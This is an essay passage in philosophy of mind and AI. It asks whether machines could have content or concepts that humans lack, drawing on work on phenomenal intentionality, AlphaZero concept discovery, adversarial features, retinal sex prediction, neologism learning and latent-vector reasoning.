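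The environment is also a problem for the view that experience determines meaning. Putnam's two women on Earth and Twin Earth could have exactly the same experiences, yet their "water" thoughts are about different liquids. Some supporters of the view reply that the women's thoughts share a single content, which picks out different liquids in different surroundings. Others say that each thought has two contents, one that experience determines and one that also depends on the environment. Both replies are workable, but on either of them experience alone doesn't determine which liquid a thought is about.

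### What follows for a machine without experience

Anderson summarises the theory as implying that a system without phenomenal consciousness has no genuine mental states with content, no matter how well it tracks things or how flexibly it behaves. This is a stronger claim than many supporters need. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the "all" in the strong and moderate claims covers only actual intentional states, so other kinds of intentionality, unrelated to consciousness, might be possible. The theory therefore can't be used to prove that an unconscious machine with content is impossible, though such a machine would be a counterexample if somebody built one.

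The theory applies to machines that already exist. Suppose it is true and today's language models have no experience. On the strong view, they then have no intentional states. Searle's view has the same result, because nothing in them is a disposition to have conscious states. Loar, Horgan and Tienson think unfelt states can get content from their connections with felt ones. A language model would have no felt states of its own, so its states could get content this way only if connections with other people's experiences were enough.

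On Kriegel's view, an unconscious machine could have content. His ideal interpreter might ascribe "malignant tumour" to one of the program's states, just as it might ascribe a belief to a sleeping doctor. The content would be derived, because it would depend on the interpreter's conscious thoughts. But humans might be unable to express it, because an ideal interpreter might make sense of the machine using experiences and concepts that no human has. This is an inference from Kriegel's account, which was meant to explain human minds. So even someone who traces all content back to experience can allow an unconscious machine to have contents that we lack.

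Any of these conclusions could change if consciousness consists in tracking the world or in having the right functional organisation, and the phenomenal intentionality theory is compatible with either possibility. If the right organisation is enough for consciousness, a machine that has it would have experience as well as content, and we would have been wrong to call it unconscious.

### Whether experience is necessary, or even enough

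Masi argues that meaning requires experience. He distinguishes operational meaning, which a system shows by using symbols competently, from intrinsic meaning, which symbols have for a subject. Cameras and limbs would improve a machine's competence, but he thinks they would only give it more numbers. Someone who has never tasted an apple can't learn what it tastes like from any description, and a language model has never tasted, seen or touched anything.

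Blind people are a difficult case for this argument, because they understand colour words without having seen colours. Masi replies that they have experiences of sound, touch, taste and smell, which a machine lacks. But none of these is an experience of red. If a blind woman's word "red" gets its meaning from people who can see, a language model's word might too. Masi needs to explain why having other kinds of experience makes the difference.

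Masi also cites Project Prakash, in which doctors in India treated children aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth. When they first gained sight, the children struggled to recognise by eye objects they knew by touch, but they improved within days. He takes this to show that meaning comes partly from connecting different kinds of experience. The children did have to learn the connection between sight and touch, but a robot with a camera and pressure sensors would have to learn it too. The study therefore doesn't show that the meaning came from the experience rather than the learning.

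*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues instead that meaning doesn't depend on anyone's experience of it. The paper distinguishes structural meaning, which consists of relations among concepts, from conscious access to it. For example, when Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical notion of a group, it had many consequences that no one had thought of. The paper concludes that a language model can understand by responding to the structure of meaning.

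The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. There may be facts about groups that nobody has thought about, but it doesn't follow that any state of a machine is about them. A content can exist in the abstract, like one of Lewis's possible languages, without any system having it. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also argue that texts by people and by language models share a statistical pattern found in quantum physics. This adds little, since they concede that a program that pasted together existing texts would produce the same pattern. They say their main argument doesn't depend on the quantum claims.

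The two sides disagree most clearly about Frank Jackson's thought experiment, in which a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Masi thinks she gains knowledge that no physical information could have given her. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi think she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood, but no additional meaning.

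Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness would not be enough to make a language model's words mean anything to it. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs she can't read. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they have meaning only for people who know the script. Krzanowski thinks she lacks commitment to a claim about how things are, one that could be right or wrong for the copier herself. He doesn't say whether experience is also necessary.

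Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory can accept all of this. The copier has contentful experiences of the pen, the paper and the shapes of the signs, and the case shows only that these experiences don't give the hieroglyphs their meaning. This still matters for chatbots, because a conscious language model might experience something, perhaps a kind of hum, whenever it processed the word "tumour", without the experience having any connection with tumours.

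### Four possible outcomes

Whether original content needs experience and whether a given machine has experience are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Machine without experience | Machine with experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Original content needs experience** | Original content is absent. Words it has inherited can carry human meanings, but no more than those. | Its experiences have content, though its words may mean nothing to it. Its content could be poorer than ours, equal or richer. |
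| **Original content doesn't need experience** | Functional content could be absent, equal to ours or richer, depending on its causes, training and organisation. Phenomenal content is absent. | Functional content has the same three possibilities. Phenomenal content could also match ours or go beyond it. |

Kriegel's interpreter could give the machine's internal states derived content that goes beyond ours, so it is an exception to the limit in the top left.

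In the bottom-left case, a machine might be able to think everything we can put into words, and more. But if phenomenal content is a separate kind of content, the machine would still lack the content specific to seeing red or tasting an apple. It would be richer than us in functional content and poorer in phenomenal content, so neither of us would be richer overall. If Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi are right that experience adds no new meaning, lacking experience wouldn't make the machine's meanings any poorer, and they could be richer than ours overall.

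Nobody knows whether current AI systems are conscious, so on the moderate theory, nobody knows whether they have any original content either. On a purely functional theory, we could find out what a machine means without first finding out whether it is conscious.

### Whether a wider range of feeling means richer content

A conscious machine might have experiences quite unlike ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that biological minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. They argue that digital minds could have much stronger claims to resources than humans do, either because huge numbers of them could each benefit from very little or because a single one could benefit far more than any person. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* calls them "super-beneficiaries", minds that would be much better than people at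 turning resources into well-being.

This argument is about how much their lives could matter, not about what they could mean. A million copies of a mind that all feel the same joy may have a million times the well-being of one copy, but together they have exactly the same contents as that one. Running a mind a thousand times faster would give it more experience in an hour, but no new kinds of experience.

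If a machine could feel pain ten times worse than any human pain, its pain might still represent the same thing, such as damage to part of its body. Perhaps pain also represents how bad the damage is, in which case the machine's pain would represent a degree of badness that no human pain does. But English can still describe that degree as the one represented by pain ten times worse than any human pain. A machine might also be aware of far more at once, and see a pattern across ten thousand scans at a glance. A pathologist could state the same pattern after going through the scans one by one, though she would never experience it all at once.

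New kinds of feeling are the best candidates for new content. Human colour vision depends on three types of receptor. If each type could register only ten levels of light, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations, and a machine with a fourth type would have 10,000. Two surfaces that looked identical to us could look different to the machine. We could detect the same difference with an instrument and describe it in terms of wavelengths, so we could still grasp the additional functional content. But we might lack the experience of seeing the machine's new colours.

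Whether that is a lack of content depends on what colour experiences represent. Chalmers, Pautz and Mendelovici take them to represent simple qualities that can't be captured by describing light. On this view, the machine's experiences could represent qualities that no human experience does. We could still refer to such a quality as "the colour the machine sees when it looks at this tile", but we would be like Mary in her room, able to talk about a quality without knowing what it is like. If Mary gains only a new way of accessing content she already had when she first sees colour, the machine's new colours would likewise be new ways of representing differences that our instruments can already measure.

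Loar and Pautz effectively limit phenomenal content to perception and other sensory states, so on their views a machine with a wider range of feelings than ours would directly gain only additional sensory contents. Pitt and Strawson think that abstract thoughts also have a distinctive feel. If they are right, a machine might have thoughts that no human can have, because no human can have the experiences that constitute them.

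Even then, the machine wouldn't be richer than us in phenomenal content unless it also had all our experiences. If it saw a thousand new colours but had never felt pain or tasted an apple, the machine and humans would each have contents that the other lacked. The same may already be true of bats and humans, if finding a moth by its echoes feels like something to a bat.

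## Concepts that machines use and people lacked

Researchers have searched real systems for concepts like those of the imaginary diagnostic program, which divides one kind of growth into two. If we grant that the systems' states have functional content, we can ask whether any of them represent something people had no concept of, and whether people could learn it. Chess is a good place to start because we know fairly well, from centuries of books and recorded games, which concepts human players have.

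### Searching AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. AlphaZero plays better than any person, but much of what it learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal states.

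Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that a machine has and people lack. They write M for what a machine knows and H for what people know, so these concepts are in M − H. Most research on the inside of neural networks looks for concepts in M ∩ H, which both have. The paper's best-known example of knowledge in M − H comes from Go, where AlphaGo, a program related to AlphaZero, surprised the champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in one of their games.

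They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, something useful for a task with irrelevant information removed. They also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's vectors, as a linear probe does. At each position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, the positions along the chosen line should score higher for that concept than those along a rejected line. So the researchers looked for the vector v that minimises

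‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's vector at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is its vector at the same step of the rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, tends to be smallest when most of v's entries are zero, so minimising it strips out irrelevant information. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

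As written, these conditions allow a vector of zeros, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the minimum gap is 1, the vectors have two entries, and we compare the lines at two steps. The first entry is 2 higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is 1 higher at one step and 1 lower at the other. The smallest vector that meets the conditions is (0.5, 0), which gives the second entry no weight.

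The researchers checked the method on familiar concepts with labelled examples. In the preprint of the same study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that vectors for the presence of particular pieces met the conditions on 99 per cent of new examples, and vectors for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish met them on 76 per cent.

Most vectors the search produces stand for familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find more advanced ones, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

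The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's own positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

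The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each, uʰ and uᵃ. The novelty score of a concept is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

the error in rebuilding v from the human games minus the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if the score was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

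A concept with a high score is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people may still have the concept. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky to carry out with limited time. The preprint notes that human players often choose safer moves or simplify a winning position, whereas AlphaZero plays without regard to how long a win takes.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

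Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. The preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their scores anonymously. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

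| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement is therefore less certain than the published figure suggests.

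The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers did compare their artificial student with one that studied random positions. Studying any set of strange AlphaZero moves might have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they search for unobvious ideas anyway. Researchers could check by teaching each player one concept and testing them on that concept and another. If the players improved equally on both, they probably picked up a general habit.

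The scores may also understate what the players learned because, according to the preprint, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. The study is too small to be conclusive, and the researchers present it only as a proof of concept.

### New concepts or new combinations

One of the puzzles illustrates what the players may have learned. White can move a bishop to a good square immediately, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to the good square. By drawing the pawn forward, this seemingly pointless detour weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

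Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues write more generally that the concepts they discovered often combine and apply familiar ones in ways that depart from the usual principles of chess. They use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have.

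Some of the difference may be only a matter of priorities. AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on how much the pieces are worth, and more on space and on how active the pieces are. A player who puts less weight on space still has the concept of space. In one case that the preprint describes, a grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind, although he or she had found AlphaZero's move in the first round before missing it in the last.

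Schut and colleagues reply that a description in words will always make a new concept sound like old ones, because words come attached to existing ideas. This is a reasonable point, but it makes their claim hard to test. They admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Perhaps the puzzles share a single idea that nobody has yet put into words, or perhaps the vector combines several ideas. If a grandmaster could explain the idea and use it to sort new positions as the vector does, that would be much better evidence than a few more solved puzzles.

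Even if the concepts are new, they don't make AlphaZero's meanings richer than ours in the sense of containment. A chess concept picks out some of the possible positions or lines of play, and people can describe every position on a chessboard. In principle, they could also define the concept by writing out the network's calculation. AlphaZero may have had more concepts than any chess player was using, but people could already have expressed the content of those concepts, and the grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn to use at least some of them.

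A later chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, makes a stronger claim about how far machines depart from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six human concepts, including the knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight), in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The probes' accuracy fell from as high as 85 per cent in early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent in deep layers. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

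The results don't establish that the deep layers contain concepts that people lack. If half the positions contain a given concept, guessing would score 50 per cent, so the low scores show mainly that the probes couldn't find human concepts in those layers. The network may have used those concepts in its early layers and then discarded them, since by the end it only has to choose a move. To show that the deep layers contain new concepts, researchers would have to identify one and work out what it does, as Schut and colleagues tried to.

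### Image features that look like noise

Some image classifiers appear to rely on patterns that people can't see, whereas chess players can see the same board as AlphaZero. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A picture may still look exactly like a dog to people while the network labels it a cat with high confidence.

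Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such mistakes, which many researchers had taken to be bugs, happen because the network responds to patterns that really help to tell dogs from cats. They call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer but tiny changes to the picture can reverse them.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Each pixel is on average 0.1 units brighter than some midpoint in pictures of dogs and 0.1 units darker in pictures of cats, and it varies randomly by about 5 units either way. A single pixel then gives the right answer only about 50.8 per cent of the time. But let f(x) be the sum of all 10,000 differences from the midpoint. For dogs, f(x) averages 1,000, with a standard deviation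 of 500 if the pixels vary independently, so its sign is right about 98 per cent of the time. If we darken every pixel of a dog picture by 0.2 units, which is too little for anyone to see, the average falls to −1,000, and a network that classifies by the sign of f(x) will nearly always answer "cat".

If y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature f is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

meaning that on average it points to the right answer. It is non-robust if the worst small change δ to each picture makes it point the wrong way:

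E[min y · f(x + δ)] < 0.

In the example, the first quantity is 1,000, and the second is −1,000 if δ can change each pixel by up to 0.2 units.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on real pictures. They altered each picture until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", so to a person the whole set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts that a network can classify well after training on non-robust features alone. Training on dogs labelled "cat" helped the new network recognise real cats, so the invisible changes must have carried information about cats.

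### "Grue" and whether the features are real

A pattern may predict well and still seem too artificial to count as a real property. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem. An object is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the grue claim implies that emeralds first observed after that date will be blue, which nobody expects.

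We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before the date and to green things not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if observed before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, because people have used it in many successful predictions.

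Entrenchment gives us a reason to prefer our own words, but it depends on what people have said and done, and a network with a different history could have different entrenched features. Non-robust features also predict better than "grue". A network that relies on them continues to classify new pictures correctly, while predictions that emeralds are grue will fail after the date. So we can't dismiss these features as unreal just because we never thought of them.

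The features behind adversarial examples might still be artefacts. In 2020, Cameron Buckner asked whether they are suitable objects for scientific study or only by-products of how networks process images. Artefacts can be informative, as when a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the sun was, even though it isn't part of the landscape. A predictive pattern in pictures of dogs might come from the dogs themselves, such as a fine texture in their fur, or from the cameras and the way people collected the pictures. It might also exist only for one network.

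Researchers disagree about how often each of these explanations applies. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are entangled with things people recognise, which would make them much less alien than they look. For example, a network might respond to a small but highly predictive part of the picture, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, and in this sense not real features, because a network can't learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular network rather than predictive features of the data.

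We can test these explanations in individual cases. If a feature also helps networks with a different design, it isn't a quirk of one network. If it still works on pictures that other people took with other cameras, it probably isn't an artefact of the collection. A feature that passed both tests would be a good candidate for a real property that people had missed.

Such a feature would add to the fine distinctions a machine can draw. People couldn't learn to see it, just as they can't learn to see the polarisation of light, but they could measure it with a computer and name it. The sum of pixel differences in the example is easy to define in English and arithmetic.

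It is also unclear whether the network's state represents the feature itself. Training rewarded the network for identifying dogs, so on a teleosemantic theory the state might mean "dog" instead.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Medical images provide a clearer case of a machine detecting a familiar property in an unfamiliar way. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance.

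Researchers usually score such networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and Poplin's network reached 0.97. Nobody had yet replicated this result when Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues discussed it in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020).

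Replications followed the next year, with lower scores. The network in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, had an AUC of 0.93. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 in a more varied group of patients. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the first network's accuracy as 86.5 per cent on photographs from the database that supplied its training images, and 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. This drop suggests that part of the network's success depended on peculiarities of that database. But 78.6 per cent is still far better than chance, so the photographs must show real differences between men's and women's retinas.

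People have since identified some of them. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same group measured features that ophthalmologists already had names for. In young adults, women's retinas looked greener and bluer, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) was more oval, and one of the arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical formula that combined such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. Because a formula combined them, this doesn't show that a doctor could judge sex by eye.

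Training seems to help doctors do that too. In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues reported that ophthalmologists who started at chance improved significantly after learning to look for features that a network had helped identify. People had overlooked these features but could see at least some of them once they knew where to look.

It isn't clear whether the networks also use something nobody has named. They score higher than the formula in some studies, but those studies involved different people and photographs. A network might measure the known features more precisely, or add up hundreds of weak clues that would each make sense to an ophthalmologist.

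In either case, "male" and "female" are familiar concepts, so if the network's output has content, people could already express it in English. Any new concepts would have to be among the network's intermediate features, such as a particular pattern of blood vessels, and the features researchers have found so far are easy to describe.

### Giving a machine's concept a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for the unfamiliar concepts that researchers find in machines. If we say that a network has a state for "sentiment", we are likely to assume that the state means what we mean by that word. A new word would remind us that the machine's concept may be different.

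Their method, neologism learning, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary as a single token with its own starting vector. The researchers write prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each with one response that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new vector, to make the fitting response more probable than the other. Because the model's other parameters stay fixed, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

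Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture a language model's concept of a good answer. They had Google's model Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" the new word, even though the training had never included "not".

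So the new word combined with ordinary English, as a real word would. To find out whether it names a concept that people lack, we would first need to ask Gemma for "good" answers and see how it scores them. If the scores were the same and the answers were similar, the new word might just mean "good".

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap.

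Gemma could also describe some of the words, although its training had included no descriptions of them. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the new words. Fuller descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 39 per cent for the best single-word synonym for each concept.

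Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make the language model Gemma give single-sentence answers. One synonym Gemma offered for that word was, surprisingly, "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to four. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that means brevity to machines but not to people.

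This may exaggerate the difference. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. Other odd synonyms may come from the method. The researchers started each new word's vector at the vector of an ordinary word. The word for short answers started at "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for answers that often use "like" started at "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". In these cases, Gemma may have been describing the starting point as well as the meaning the word gained in training.

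In nearly all these experiments, people chose the concept and taught it to the machine, so the results are better evidence that a model can learn our concepts than that we can learn a model's. The most interesting exception is a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can easily define this property but would find it very hard to judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word in the prompt, and 28 per cent with five examples instead. The researchers also trained words for short answers and for answers with more numbers, and Gemma could combine the three. When asked for all three properties at once, it scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, on a measure that combines the success rates for each property.

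The results are therefore relevant to both how many concepts a system has and how freely it can combine them. If people had a word for an unfamiliar concept, they could use it in sentences and ask a model to use the concept alongside ones they already understood. They might even use the word before they fully understood it, by deferring to the machine about when it applied.

However, a new word need not add content. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing language may be able to describe any machine concept, though perhaps only at great length. They compare this to having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. Mathematicians avoid this problem by defining terms, such as "group" for any collection and operation that satisfy certain rules. If a machine defined a new mathematical concept this way, anyone who could follow the definition could acquire the concept. Concepts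 that a machine uses but cannot define would be harder cases. The questionnaire descriptions suggest how much of such concepts ordinary language can recover. For flattery and short answers, the descriptions worked about as well as the trained vectors. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, although the property can be stated in one short English sentence.

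## Content carried by vectors instead of words

Hewitt and colleagues gave language models new words, each represented inside the model by a vector that nobody had to define. Other researchers leave words out and let models reason or exchange information in vectors. They regard text as a bottleneck, because a model has to reduce thousands of numbers to a single token at each step. If they are right, a model's internal states may carry content that its own sentences don't express. But that alone wouldn't show that people's sentences can't express it.

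### Capacity and content

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, carries at most 65,536 bits. Carrying that many in text would take nearly 4,000 tokens, or several pages.

These figures limit how many different states a token or a vector can be in, but some of the differences between states may mean nothing. Suppose a hospital thermometer displays 37.4182956 degrees, but its readings wobble by a tenth of a degree. Each digit after the first decimal place adds about 3.3 bits to the display, but a nurse learns nothing more about the patient from it. Similarly, suppose we could round every number in the vector to 4 bits without changing anything the model did next. On most theories of content, differences in the other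 49,152 bits would mean nothing, because training didn't select for them and they play no part in the model's inferences or behaviour. On a purely causal theory, such a difference might have content, but only if something outside the model regularly caused it.

An experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a model can ignore differences between vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the starting vectors for two countries,

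(1 − α) × (first country) + α × (second country),

where α ran from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the model's internal vector moved smoothly as the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some value of α. A thousand different blends could carry about 10 bits, but the later layers reduce them to something close to a choice between two countries, which is 1 bit. The points in between don't stand for a thousand intermediate countries.

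### Reasoning in vectors

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. But each time the system picks a token, only that token's starting vector becomes the next input. If the model gives "lung" a probability of 0.4 and "liver" 0.35, and the system picks "lung", the next input doesn't record that "liver" was a close second. Attention still gives later steps some access to the earlier vectors, so the information isn't entirely lost.

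Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the choice of a token. Their method, called Coconut for "chain of continuous thought", works like this:

1. After the question, a marker switches the model from words to vectors.
2. The vector from the last layer becomes the next input, without any conversion into a token. This happens a fixed number of times.
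3. A second marker switches the model back to words, and it gives its answer.

The model learns to do this in stages. It first trains on solutions that people or programs have written out in words. Next, one or two vectors replace the first written step, then vectors replace the first two steps, and so on. The training penalty covers only the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model might learn more effective representations of reasoning this way than human language provides.

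The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, mainly using school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and puzzles about invented categories (ProsQA). In a ProsQA puzzle, the model might read that Alex is a grimpus and every grimpus is a rorpus, along with many distracting facts, and then have to choose which of two other categories Alex belongs to.

| Method | ProsQA, % correct | GSM8k, % correct |
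|---|---|---|
| Answer with no reasoning | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Reasoning in words | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning in vectors (Coconut) | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Empty pause tokens, same staged training | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| No vectors or pauses, same staged training | 95.5 | 21.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat reasoning in words by almost 20 percentage points and used 14.2 tokens or vectors per answer instead of 49.4. But the model did nearly as well with identical pause tokens in place of the vectors, and these carry no information about the puzzle. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the staged training, so the result gives little support to the idea that the vectors express something words can't. In mathematics, the vectors did help, since Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with pauses, but reasoning in words scored higher than both.

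When Hao and colleagues converted the model's first vector for a mathematics problem into tokens, they often found intermediate quantities that a written solution would also contain. The vectors also depended heavily on written reasoning during training. When the researchers skipped the written-reasoning stages and trained the model to use vectors from the start, it did no better than a model that answered without reasoning. A later method, CODI, ties vectors to written reasoning even more closely. It trains a model that reasons in vectors to match, at certain steps, the internal states of a model that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

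### Many search paths in one vector

Coconut's vectors may have a different advantage, in that one vector can keep several options open where a written step would name one. Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after its first vector in one puzzle and made it continue in words. Its probabilities were spread over several categories that Alex, the puzzle's subject, might lead to, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. When the model switched to words after the second vector instead, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which lay on a different branch from "lempus".

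*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically how this could work. The task uses a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The model receives the links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to determine which destination can be reached from the start. For example, the points could be airports and the links one-way flights. Suppose there are flights from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and G to F. Which destination can a traveller starting at A reach, E or F?

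In the construction, each airport v has its own vector **u**ᵥ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the model's vector is

**t**_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × (the sum of **u**ᵥ for every v in V_c),

where V_c is the set of airports within c flights of the start, and |V_c| is the number of airports in it. In the example:

- **t**₀ = **u**_A
- **t**₁ = (**u**_A + **u**_B + **u**_C) / √3
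- **t**₂ = (**u**_A + **u**_B + **u**_C + **u**_D + **u**_E) / √5

Two layers are enough for a network to compute each vector from the previous one. The first layer attaches each flight's origin and destination to a marker for that flight. In the second, attention finds every flight whose origin is in the current vector and adds all their destinations at once. A filter then removes weak traces of other airports and gives the remaining airports equal weight. To answer the question, the model compares **t**₂ with the two candidates. The inner product of **t**₂ with **u**_E is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and with **u**_F it is 0, so the answer is E.

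Zhu and colleagues call such a vector a superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics, though it is an ordinary sum. They prove that this method needs D steps, where D is the largest number of flights in the shortest route between any two connected airports. The best known result for reasoning in words, with a fixed number of layers, needs on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of airports. With 100 airports and D = 5, that is 5 steps compared with on the order of 10,000. But nobody has proved that reasoning in words must take that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

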